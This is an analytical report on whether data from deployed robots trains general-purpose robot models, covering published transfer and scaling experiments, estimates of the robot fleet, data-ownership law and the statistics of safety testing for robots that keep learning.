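Most of the gains so far have been on the same job that supplied the data. Weave's recordings helped Weave's robots fold laundry, and the phone-packing fleet got better at packing phones. For deployment to produce general-purpose robots, packing data would also have to help robots do unrelated work.

Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* reports that the network the company had used for handling packages learned to fold towels "without any architectural changes". This means the same network design can learn both jobs, but it doesn't show that the package data helped with towels. To show that, Figure would have to train the network on towels with and without the package data.

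### New places and objects help more than repeats

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of what makes robot data useful. The researchers collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of everyday tasks such as pouring water, and varied how many places and objects the data covered and how many demonstrations each had. They then ran more than 15,000 robot trials.

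The robot policies handled unfamiliar places and objects better when the training data covered a greater number of different places and objects. Extra demonstrations in the same place or with the same object helped up to a point, then made almost no difference. Four people used this result to plan their data collection, and in one afternoon they recorded enough for robots to succeed about 90% of the time at two tasks in new places with new objects.

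This supports Paxton's complaint about constrained jobs, but Lin and colleagues tested only whether a robot could do the same task somewhere else. The largest published results on transfer between different tasks come from developers who recorded people instead of robots.

### Generalist's scaling law

Generalist, a company that develops robot foundation models, trained its first large model on 270,000 hours of recordings of people and objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. To measure the benefit of this data, the company pretrained copies of the model on different amounts of it, then fine-tuned each copy on the same 16 sets of tasks, which included building with Lego, packing fast food and handling clothes. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) reports that more pretraining data reduced the error on all 16 sets.

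The error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the amount of pretraining data, counted in recorded sequences of actions. L(D) is the fine-tuned model's error in predicting the next action in recordings it did not train on. D_c and α are constants that Generalist fits separately for each set of tasks. D_c is the amount of data at which the formula gives an error of 1, and α controls how quickly the error falls. Generalist keeps the fine-tuning data and budget fixed, so the formula isolates the effect of pretraining.

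Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α), where α is the scaling exponent. If α were 0.2, each doubling would cut the error by 13%, and halving the error would take 32 times as much data. If α were 0.4, each doubling would cut the error by 24%, and halving it would take less than six times as much data. A developer who knows the exponent can estimate whether it would be better to buy more general data or more demonstrations of the job.

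The formula predicts zero error with unlimited data, which can't be right, because two people may reach for the same shirt in different ways and no model can predict with certainty which way comes next. A model that predicts actions well can still fail at the job, because a small error at the wrong moment can make it drop the shirt.

Generalist therefore also tested the models on real robots, in blind comparisons between versions. With only 5.6 hours of task demonstrations, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. Success rates were highest, reaching 99% in some cases, when Generalist combined all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task data. Different people had collected the pretraining and task data in entirely different places, so the improvement can't have come from pretraining on the same rooms.

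This is strong evidence of transfer from a broad mixture of activities, but it doesn't show which activities helped which. The pretraining data included laundromats as well as warehouses, so the improvement in handling clothes may have come largely from other recordings of clothes. To measure what warehouse work contributes to laundry, Generalist would have to leave laundry recordings out of pretraining.

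Model size also mattered. A version with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from additional data, while versions with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. A plateau can therefore mean that the model is too small to absorb more information, whereas Garg's oil-well formula assumes that the data has no new information left.

### How much variety matters

Generalist also writes that "data quality and diversity matters more than sheer volume". It compared eight pretraining datasets that its partners had collected in different ways. Some partners recorded people doing specific tasks, some let people do anything, and some did something in between. Generalist pretrained a model on each dataset, then fine-tuned it on ten long tasks.

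With data from one partner, which Generalist calls Partner A, error fell as recording became less restricted. This was true for dexterity, practical applications and generalization, but the differences were at most about 1%. Partner B's recordings of specific tasks did better than Partner A's unrestricted recordings on all three. How carefully a partner collects data may therefore matter as much as how varied the activities are.

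The ranking also depended on the measure. Besides average prediction error, Generalist measured how close the range of movements a model proposes stays to what people actually did. Training on the dataset that combined Partner A's two freer kinds of recording gave the worst or second-worst prediction error in each of the three groups, but the best score on the second measure in two of them. Generalist suggests that models with this combination of scores, which propose several different ways to act, can be a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

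Prediction errors differed by less than 5% even between the best and worst datasets. The comparison also doesn't list the size of each dataset, so it can't show how variety trades off against volume. Lin and colleagues provide better evidence on that trade-off because they varied the two separately.

### From one hour of robot data to one demonstration

In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, which it trained on more than 500,000 hours of recordings. The company fine-tuned the model on about an hour of robot data per task and compared it with GEN-0 and a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining.

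| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns show the effect of pretraining most clearly: it more than tripled the average success rate. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, Generalist nearly doubled the data, but it also used more computing power, improved its training methods and added reinforcement learning, so the rise from 64% to 99% can't all be credited to the additional recordings.

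GEN-1 also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. A robot with a 99% success rate would almost never manage such a streak, so GEN-1's rate on this simple task was probably well above 99%. Generalist achieved this without a large fleet at customers' sites, which is some evidence against the claim that only deployment can raise success rates by the last few percentage points. But the company says that not every task it tried reached 99%, and that some jobs need a higher rate than that.

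GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0, and Generalist partly credits the robot's own experience. Similarly, in the T-shirt experiment by Amin and colleagues, practice mostly made a competent robot faster. Broad recordings of people may be enough to make a robot competent, while its own attempts may do more to improve speed and reliability.

The next model, GEN-1.5, needed even less instruction. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that it could sometimes do a new task after a single demonstration, without any further training. It works like giving a chatbot an example in the prompt:

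1. Someone records the task once, either with a pair of handheld grippers or on the robot. The recording lasts 3 to 12 seconds and includes the movements as well as the images.
2. The model has a memory of 30 seconds. The operator places the recording there, and the rest of the memory holds what the robot is sensing now.
3. The model works out the goal from the example and starts moving the robot, although the objects may be in different positions.

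This worked 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. When Generalist instead gave the model ten small training updates on five minutes of demonstrations, the average rose to 83%. A single update on one minute of data raised it to 66.5%.

The developers hadn't trained the model to learn from examples in this way. They think the ability came from pretraining, perhaps because physical work involves many repeated motions and the model had learned to continue them. They changed the model's design and training methods during the eight months of pretraining, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from data.

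Some results are hard to explain as memorization. After five minutes of demonstrations with a brush, the robot swept a block into a bowl using a banana. Given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched nearly 1.9 million pretraining scenes and found nothing very similar. Generalist also prompted the robot with demonstrations from a simulator, which worked for some tasks even though the pretraining data contained no simulation.

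A success rate of 59% is far too low for most paid work, and the tasks were much simpler than packing an order. If the method keeps improving, it could raise or lower the value of deployment. Companies could put robots into new jobs faster and start collecting data sooner. But a competitor that had never done those jobs could also enter them with a few minutes of demonstrations, so an earlier entrant's records would protect it less.

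### What a library robot learned about reading

Unlike any of Generalist's tests, the library experiment by Grannen and colleagues used records from a robot at work to improve a different skill. Their robot, Scanford, photographed shelves of Chinese, Japanese and Korean books in a working library, where many of the labels were faded, damaged or partly hidden. The researchers used the images to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters that takes images and text.

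After the catalog check, 5,019 of 8,232 images remained for training. The model's accuracy on 71 other hand-labeled shelf images rose from 32.4% (23 images) to 71.8% (51 images). Google's Gemini, which had no training on the library's data, got 43.7%.

The more interesting test used pictures of text from outside the library. The researchers chose the hardest examples, with blurred, curved or partly covered writing, from two public collections.

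| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Library books | 32.4% | 71.8% |
| Difficult English text | 24.8% | 46.6% |
| Difficult Chinese text | 30.8% | 38.0% |

The robot's records therefore improved a skill beyond the job it was doing. English improved more than Chinese, which is surprising because the books were in Asian languages. The call numbers on their spines, which consist of letters and digits, may be part of the reason. Fine-tuning may also have taught the model to answer in the expected form, which would raise the score without improving its reading. Grannen and colleagues didn't fine-tune a second model on the same number of ordinary photographs of text, so it is unclear how much the robot's images in particular added.

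The gains nearly stopped after about 1,350 images, or an hour and a half of scanning. The remaining 3,700 images barely improved results on the library task or the tests outside it. The sceptics expect such a plateau when one robot repeats one job, although a larger model or a more varied collection of books might have delayed it.

Transfer was also easier for Scanford than it would be for a packing robot, because the model that improved only reads. Fixed software chose the camera heights and moved the robot along the aisle, so the experiment doesn't show whether recorded movements from one job help with the movements of another. Springenberg's robot got better at pressing coffee but not at folding boxes, which suggests that they may not help.

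Grannen and colleagues recommend choosing jobs slightly beyond what the model can already do. If the job is too easy, the model has nothing to learn, and if it is too hard, people have to make so many corrections that collecting the data takes too much work. This advice is hard for a commercial developer to follow because customers would prefer the easy job. The library could tolerate a model that misread most shelves at first because a misread title does little harm and can be caught by checking it against the catalog.

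### Figure's 30 homes

Figure has worked in both industry and homes, but it built its most general model on recordings of people. Its Index dataset contains more than 16 million first-person videos from 108 countries and regions, according to 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026). Figure pays people to use an app to film themselves doing chores or their jobs. Users can also hire someone through the app to do housework and record it.

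In September 2026, Figure tested a model called Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots had to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds, in homes and with objects that were new to the model. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that Figure had trained the model on all three tasks elsewhere.

Trials counted only if the robot finished the whole task. It had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, or fold four towels and place them in a basket. Running out of time or needing a person to step in for safety counted as a failure. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) gives the results for each task:

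| Task | Successes in 140 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | 94 | 67% |
| Folding towels | 87 | 62% |
| Tidying toys | 56 | 40% |
| All three | 237 of 420 | 56% |

The model that Figure trained without Index completed only 9% of its trials, although it had the same design and task data as the model trained with Index. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind.

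The baseline was weak, however, because it started from random values, whereas Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a model already trained on images and text. Part of the gap may therefore reflect general visual knowledge that a developer could get more cheaply elsewhere. Comparing Index with the same number of hours of data from working robots would have been more useful for judging the value of deployment data.

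Figure also points out that none of the three tasks made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data. This limits how much the model can have specialized, but a single task could still account for about 300,000 videos if Figure counts the share by number of videos and used all 16 million. As with Generalist's clothes, the robot may have learned to fold towels mostly from people folding towels.

Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, was unimpressed, arguing that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. Sunday's model had folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%. But each of those attempts involved one item, while Figure's 62% success rate was for folding four towels. If the towels were equally difficult and success on each were independent of the others, Figure's rate would be about 89% per towel, which is closer to Sunday's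 rate but still much lower.

Nikolai Ensslen, a robotics entrepreneur, went further and took the failures as proof that imitation learning doesn't generalize at all. That is hard to reconcile with the control experiment, in which the system trained on Index succeeded six times as often as one that never trained on it. The trials don't show whether more of the same data would bring the success rate near 99%.

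Figure reports a scaling law of its own. It trained four models on different amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest, with the same model size and task data. The error in predicting the robot's next action fell smoothly with each doubling. Using the smaller models, Figure predicted the largest model's error to within 0.54% of the whole range. But this is again the error in predicting actions. The published success rates only compare a model trained without Index data to one with the full pretraining, so they can't show how many more beds the robot would make after another doubling.

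Helix 02 was trained on data collected in the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much task data, in 30 homes it had never entered. If this also holds in warehouses, a newcomer with a good base model could match an established supplier without collecting much data at each site, and the supplier's local data would give it less protection from competitors.

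### Recordings of people and records from robots

Generalist says that it trained the base models of GEN-0 and GEN-1 without robot data, using recordings from inexpensive devices that people wore during their activities. Its earlier GEN-0 post had credited "data collection devices and robots" for its data operations, but the later statement explicitly rules out robot data in pretraining. Together with Figure's results, this strongly supports collecting large and varied physical data, but it doesn't equally support putting robots to work.

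The distinction is not so sharp, since some of the people made the recordings while doing real jobs. A factory can therefore provide valuable data before it has any robots. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with the property company Brookfield, which owns 160 million square feet of logistics space along with homes and offices. Figure wants to record people working there. With its workers' consent, a warehouse operator could similarly charge a developer to record their movements, even if it has never used that developer's robots.

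Recordings of people still leave out the robot's own mistakes, such as putting two sheets of sticky cardboard on the table at once. Deployment data may therefore be most useful for further training a model that has already learned broadly from people.

Robot data can also make recordings of people more useful. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its π0.5 model on a mixture of the two, treating a person's hands as another kind of robot. For example, the robot data showed how to place eggs in a carton, while the human video showed how to sort them by color. Human video helped most when the model's earlier training had covered many tasks, places and kinds of robot. Deployment could provide some of that variety if the robots did different jobs, though a developer could also get it by paying people to operate robots in many places.

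A fair test would train two copies of one base model, one on 10,000 hours of records from packing robots and the other on 10,000 hours of recordings of people. The developer would fine-tune both on the same small set of laundry demonstrations and compare them on real robots. A third copy without the extra 10,000 hours would show whether either source had helped. Generalist already compares data from different partners in a similar way. Adding a fleet's records as another source would measure how much packing data improves a robot's performance on laundry.

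## How much data exists, who holds it and how fast it could matter

The world's factories have millions of robots, but very few could supply data to a developer who wanted 10,000 hours of packing records for such a comparison. In September 2026, the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* put the number of working industrial robots at 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 of them in 2025.

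### Five million robots, mostly repeating themselves

If each of those robots ran for 4,000 hours a year, together they would run for 20 billion hours, or about 2.3 million years. That is 23 times the 100,000 years in Goldberg's data gap, so a small fraction of those hours would be enough to close the gap if they were useful for training.

Most of the hours that industrial robots work are of little use for training a robot foundation model. The International Federation of Robotics' *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* (2026) bases its counts on an international standard, which defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable arm. A robot can meet this definition without a camera or a learned policy. A typical welding arm replays movements that an engineer programmed, and if its cycle lasts a minute, it repeats that cycle 240,000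 times in 4,000 hours. Suppose every one of the 5 million robots had ten different one-minute programs. Played once each, they would last about 830,000 hours, which is less than twice what Generalist recorded from people for GEN-1. This overestimates the variety, because many robots run the same program as their neighbors. A program also doesn't show how to respond when a part is in the wrong place, which is what a robot foundation model most needs to learn.

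Mobile robots make more decisions, but their records only cover movement around the floor, so the data can't be used to train an arm to grip a slippery bag. Amazon says it has deployed its one millionth robot and operates in more than 300 facilities. The best traffic model in *DEEPFLEET* trained on about 5 million robot-hours, which a fleet of a million would produce in five hours. Amazon therefore has far more traffic data than it has reported using.

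Other companies' mobile robots are also growing in number. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a republished press release from the federation, reports sales of 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, up 21%. Most of these also move goods without picking up individual items.

### What humanoids are doing

Humanoids could supply richer data because they have arms and cameras and could, in principle, do many jobs. Estimates of their number vary widely. For 2025, the federation counted about 7,000, counting only full-size machines for professional use, while IDC (2026), a market research company, counted more than 18,000. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide estimates of 19,100 and more than 22,000. It also reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies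 alone shipped over 30,000.

A shipped robot may never work in a factory. IDC found that more than 85% of the robots shipped in 2025 went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said in Reuters's *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) that many of the robots in its smaller count weren't doing productive work either. Research institutions had bought them, or companies were using them to generate training data. Carmakers were testing "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" in each plant.

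The figures for 2026 are similar but less clear. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* reports that over 60% of shipments went to entertainment, performance, data production and research. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that over 70% went to industrial and commercial uses. The two figures could be partly consistent if "commercial" includes paid performances. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) attributes most of the third-quarter growth to shops, theme parks and public spaces.

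Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to DIGITIMES. If one in ten of them worked in a factory or warehouse for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, they would produce 7.6 million hours of records annually, about 15 times the half million hours behind GEN-1. One in ten may be too high, since 3,800 working robots would be enough to put 38 in each of a hundred plants. This rough estimate also counts every hour, however repetitive, and assumes that somebody keeps the recordings.

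The supply could be much larger by 2030, when IDC forecasts that annual humanoid shipments will pass 510,000. If one in ten of those robots did such work, they would record about 12,000 years of data in a year. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) predicts that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will take 72% of new humanoids in 2027. If the same share of the 2030 robots did such work, they would record about 84,000 years, which would nearly close Goldberg's gap. So the estimate depends less on how many humanoids companies sell than on how many do such work.

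Sales forecasts are shaky too. Bank of America estimates that companies will ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Reuters. To reach that total, by Counterpoint's count, they would have to ship about 52,000 in the fourth quarter, more than three times as many as in the third.

### How much a growing supply would help

Generalist's power law relating error to the amount of data D gives a rough idea of how much more data would help. If error is proportional to D^(−a), each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−a). With a = 0.1 and data doubling every year, the error falls by about 7% a year. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.1) = 2^10, or about 1,000 times as much data, which is ten years of doubling.

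The exponent of 0.1 is only an illustration. Nobody has published an exponent for factory deployment data, so the table also shows a more favorable one.

| Growth of the data each year | Yearly fall in error, a = 0.1 | Years to halve the error | Yearly fall in error, a = 0.3 | Years to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.9% | 80 | 2.6% | 27 |
| Doubling | 6.7% | 10 | 18.8% | 3.3 |
| Fourfold | 12.9% | 5 | 34.0% | 1.7 |

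The number of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025. Humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were almost four times those of a year earlier. Usable data could matter within a few years if it grows as fast as humanoid shipments, but it will hardly matter within a career if it grows only as fast as the number of industrial robots.

D is the total amount of data collected so far, so a fleet has to keep expanding for its data to keep doubling at a steady pace. A fleet of fixed size doubles its first year's data in the second year, then needs two years for the next doubling and four for the one after that. With a = 0.1, it would need over a thousand years to halve the error it had after its first year.

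The benefit also depends on how much data a developer already has. Suppose a company starts with 500,000 hours of varied recordings and adds all 7.6 million hours from the estimate above. Its data grows about 16-fold, and with a = 0.1 its model's error falls by 24%. If it can use only a tenth of those hours because rivals hold the rest, the error falls by 9%. Both figures assume that an hour of factory recordings is as useful for training as an hour of varied human activity, which Paxton would dispute.

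A fall in prediction error may also raise a robot's success rate by more or less than the size of the fall suggests. If a plug fits only when the robot places it within a millimeter, halving the typical error from 4 millimeters to 2 barely changes the success rate, while halving it from 1.6 to 0.8 could turn a robot that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. This makes it hard to say how much sooner a given amount of data would produce a useful robot.

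Developers are also improving their methods while they collect data. Generalist nearly doubled its data between GEN-0 and GEN-1. If a = 0.1, that would have cut the prediction error by less than 7%. Either this small drop in error raised the success rate a lot, or Generalist's other improvements accounted for most of the gain. Whenever a company grows its fleet and changes its model at the same time, it will probably be hard to separate the two effects.

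### Longer histories and more products

Amazon's sales forecasts offer a rare measurement of which kind of extra data helps a large company. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used the company's own retail records to separate two ways of having more data: a larger number of products, N, and a longer sales history for each product, T. In theory, both should help, but with diminishing returns, and the relative error should shrink in line with

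1/√N + 1/√T.

For example, with 10,000 products and 25 weeks of history, the sum is 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21. Quadrupling the number of products lowers it only to 0.205, while quadrupling the history lowers it to 0.11. Once a company has thousands of products, adding more gains little under this formula.

The results were close to this. Forecasts improved as products stayed on sale longer, but adding products made essentially no difference. A smaller shop could therefore get much of the same benefit by selling its goods for long enough. Bajari was Amazon's chief economist, and a company under antitrust scrutiny benefits from a finding that a huge catalog gives little advantage.

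Last year's umbrella sales help predict this year's umbrella sales but are little help with toasters, whereas a robot that has gripped many kinds of boxes may well manage a new one. Lin and colleagues found that variety helped robots more than repetition did. In both sales forecasting and robotics, variety and repetition need to be measured separately. If a robot company reports only its total hours, readers can't tell whether its robots spent a week at each of a thousand sites or about twenty years at one, and the data from each could differ greatly in value.

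### Who may use the records

Many companies each control some of the useful recordings, so there is no single large dataset. A packing robot's supplier usually needs its customer's permission to keep video from the warehouse. The customer may allow this for repairs but not for training a model that competitors will also use. The footage can expose trade secrets, such as an unreleased product, the layout of a production line or the number of orders on a given day. Without permission to pool records, a supplier loses the across-user learning that is highly valuable in Hagiu and Wright's theory.

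Amazon avoids this problem because it both makes the robots and runs the warehouses. Xiaomi is in a similar position in its car factory. A supplier that rents out robots gets some of the same access because it keeps maintaining the machines, though its contract still has to permit that access. According to LiveNews.co.nz, renting is already the dominant business model for transport and logistics robots in the United States.

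Workers also have an interest in this data because it can record them. A camera on a packing arm may film the person at the next bench, and a sensor-equipped glove records how fast its wearer works. In the European Union, such recordings are personal data if they can identify someone, so the company needs a legal basis for using them. Consent is often a weak basis because employees may feel unable to refuse their employer. Blurring faces helps, but a record of one person's movements at a known workstation can still identify them.

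The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers more control over data from connected products, including industrial robots. For a packing arm, it works roughly like this:

- The warehouse counts as the user, whether it owns the arm or rents it. It can demand the readily available data that the arm generates, and can have the supplier send that data to another company.
- The supplier may use the non-personal data only if its contract with the warehouse allows it.
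- A company that receives the data may not use it to develop a competing robot.
- The supplier can insist on measures to protect its trade secrets, and in exceptional cases can refuse to share them.

The Act therefore makes it easier for a warehouse to hire a different repair company or analyst, but it doesn't open the supplier's data to rival robot makers. It covers raw and lightly processed data rather than what a company infers from that data, so a customer can't use the Act to demand the trained policy. The Act may not cover camera images, because its preamble excludes content that a user records, and lawyers could argue over whether a robot's video counts as such content.

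A warehouse operator could let the supplier train on its records in return for a lower price, or insist that the resulting improvements stay at its own sites. If many customers choose the second option, millions of hours of good data could exist without any developer being able to train on most of it.

### China's factories and training centers

China has the largest share of the machines. Its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts the number in operation there at around 2 million and says the country's new five-year plan directs AI research toward physical applications. China also accounted for about 78% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).

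Some people see this as a national advantage in AI. An expert quoted on the website of the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) attributes China's strength in robotics to its manufacturing capacity, its supply of components and its rapid progress from pilot projects to large deployments. These are good reasons to think China can make robots cheaply and improve them quickly, but they don't concern training data, and the case for a data advantage needs several further steps.

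China's robots would have to produce useful records to help Chinese AI developers, and most of the 2 million are ordinary industrial machines with the same limits as those elsewhere. The developers would also need access to the records, and having many robots in one country doesn't create a shared dataset. Foreign companies made 45% of the industrial robots that China installed in 2025, and Chinese factories have as much reason as factories elsewhere to keep their methods from competitors. The government could, however, encourage companies to pool their data.

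Even a successful data pool might give only a modest lead. If China had five times as much usable data as a rival country and equally good methods, its prediction error would be 15% lower if the scaling exponent a is 0.1, and 38% lower if a is 0.3. A better training method could cancel the smaller of these leads. Developers can also collect data abroad, as Figure does for its Index dataset.

China's robot training centers collect data more directly, by having people steer robots through tasks repeatedly, often in copies of shops, kitchens or production lines. Counterpoint reports that several centers use robots from Leju Robotics, which shipped 650 humanoids in the first half of 2026. AgiBot built a similar center for its open AgiBot World dataset, which contains more than a million recordings of 217 tasks, or about 3,000 hours.

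This data is purpose-collected, although shipment figures make the robots look deployed. A center can choose varied tasks and practice rare failures without stopping a customer's production line, but it has to pay for every hour of an operator's time. If 2,000 robots each had an operator for 2,000 hours a year, they would record 4 million hours, eight times GEN-1's half million. That would be a large dataset by current standards, and its developers could use it without any factory's permission.

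The centers can't easily supply unexpected situations, because somebody has to think of a problem such as sticky cardboard before an operator can practice with it. A center could get around this by recreating recent failures from working robots, so that a small amount of deployment data would guide the collection of much more data at the center.

The centers also make the humanoid boom harder to interpret, because some companies are buying robots to produce data that they hope will make robots useful enough to buy for other work. If recordings from cheap wearable devices work as well, as Generalist's results suggest they might, part of this demand could disappear before robots are in use elsewhere.

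### What developers don't publish

Developers rarely say how many hours of deployment data they used to train a model. *DEEPFLEET* is unusual in giving robot-hours for each of its models. Company announcements more often give the number of robots, picks or packages, which can suggest far more training data than the developer used. Ambi, for example, reports 150,000 hours of operation but 20,000 hours of training data. It would also help if developers separated autonomous work from remote control and reported how much data remained after they removed near-duplicates.

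Published comparisons of performance with and without deployment data are even rarer. Weave and Ultra made this comparison, but neither tested deployment data against an equal amount of purpose-collected data. Developers could publish such results without releasing any customer's video, so confidentiality only partly explains why so few do. A company might also want to avoid revealing that its fleet's data adds little, or to hide from competitors that it adds a lot.

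Intervention rates over time would show whether robots keep improving after the easy gains. Nomagic's claim that interventions roughly halved compares only two points in time. Suppose a packing arm needed help with 5% of orders in January and 2% in June. The policy may have improved, or the warehouse may have started sending glass bottles to a human packer. A monthly series would have to include the mix of goods and the model version to distinguish these explanations. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents wouldn't provide this data, because freeing a stuck bag isn't a serious incident.

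Customers are better placed than the public to get these numbers. Before letting a supplier train on its records, a warehouse operator could ask for monthly intervention rates and for tests of each new model trained with and without those records.

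## The case that learning in use undermines evaluations and safety cases

Tests of each new policy would help a warehouse operator judge whether its packing arm is still safe to work beside. But an arm that learns from its work may receive a new policy before anyone has finished testing the old one. This is a problem even if the new policies are usually better, because a safety case connects evidence to a particular system in a particular setting, and learning in use changes both. Retraining changes the policy, and as the robot improves, customers give it harder items, use it at new sites and supervise it less.

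*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts AI with aircraft software, which is frozen after certification. An AI system keeps changing as its developers retrain it, refresh its data or give it new tools. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case state the model version, setting and capability limits within which it is valid. It also says that a model update should trigger a new assessment. Wang and colleagues updated their robots so often that this rule would have required many new assessments in four hours.

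Safety engineers think their work continues after release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes this point in reply to critics who assume that a developer with a safety case can stop testing, noting that the military keeps re-evaluating its hardware and software until it retires them. Monitoring after release helps, but measuring a low failure rate takes time, and an update can mean starting the measurement over.

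### How many clean attempts a low failure rate takes

Suppose the safety case for the packing arm includes the claim that it drops a heavy item in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. If the true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For small rates it is about

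p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the arm needs about 30,000 attempts without a single failure. At 60 attempts an hour, that takes 500 hours, or three weeks of nonstop work. Every failure makes the test longer.

| Failures during the test | Attempts needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Robot-hours at 60 attempts an hour |
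|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 500 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 790 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 1,050 |
| 3 | 77,500 | 1,290 |

To pass reliably, the arm also has to fail much less often than claimed. An arm that failed on average once in 10,000 attempts would get through 30,000 without a failure only 5% of the time, while one that failed once in 100,000 would pass about 74% of the time.

A hundred arms could make 30,000 attempts in five hours, but their results can be combined only if they all run the same policy and do similar work. The fleet of Wang and colleagues collected about 60 robot-hours of data in four hours of learning, and the policy changed throughout. The test above would take 500 robot-hours for each version of the policy.

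Their separate eight-hour run produced 1,604 attempts. If one unchanging policy had made all of them without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about one in 535. If 20 versions had each made an equal share, about 80 attempts, a version with no failures in its share could still fail almost 4% of the time.

### The same problem in cars and ordinary software

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, did this calculation for self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. The number of miles that cars must drive without a death to show that they are at least this safe is

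n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

where C is the level of confidence and R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death. With C at 95%, the answer is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is low enough, the researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't "simply drive their way to safety".

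The calculation also assumes that the cars' failure rate stays the same for those years. If their developer updated the software every month, the cars would drive about 1.8 million miles on each version. A month without a death would rule out only death rates above about 150 times the human rate.

Common failures are much easier to test for. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would show that a self-driving car does no worse. A warehouse operator can likewise learn fairly quickly how often a robot arm drops boxes. But to show that an arm causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours, the operator would need three million hours without one, or about three and a half years of nonstop work by a hundred arms running the same policy.

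Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had already reached a similar conclusion about software. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer has no other reason to trust or distrust it. By their calculation, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. Testing alone doesn't justify more confidence than that, though good evidence from other sources could.

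Littlewood and Strigini's argument about repairs applies most directly to robots that learn. Fixing a fault in a program may introduce a worse one, and they saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time. A programmer who changes a few lines can at least read them and think about what else they affect, but retraining may change millions of numbers at once, and nobody can read those to find which situations the robot will now handle differently.

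Testing also becomes less productive as software improves, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130 failures. The program had become more reliable, but each gain took proportionally more testing.

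Littlewood and Strigini also considered the argument that a developer can rely on its retraining process's good record, even if nobody has tested the latest policy for long. If a process has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After a year of 52 good weekly updates, this is 53/54, or about 98%. At that rate, the developer should expect about one bad update in the following year.

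### What tests of robot policies can show

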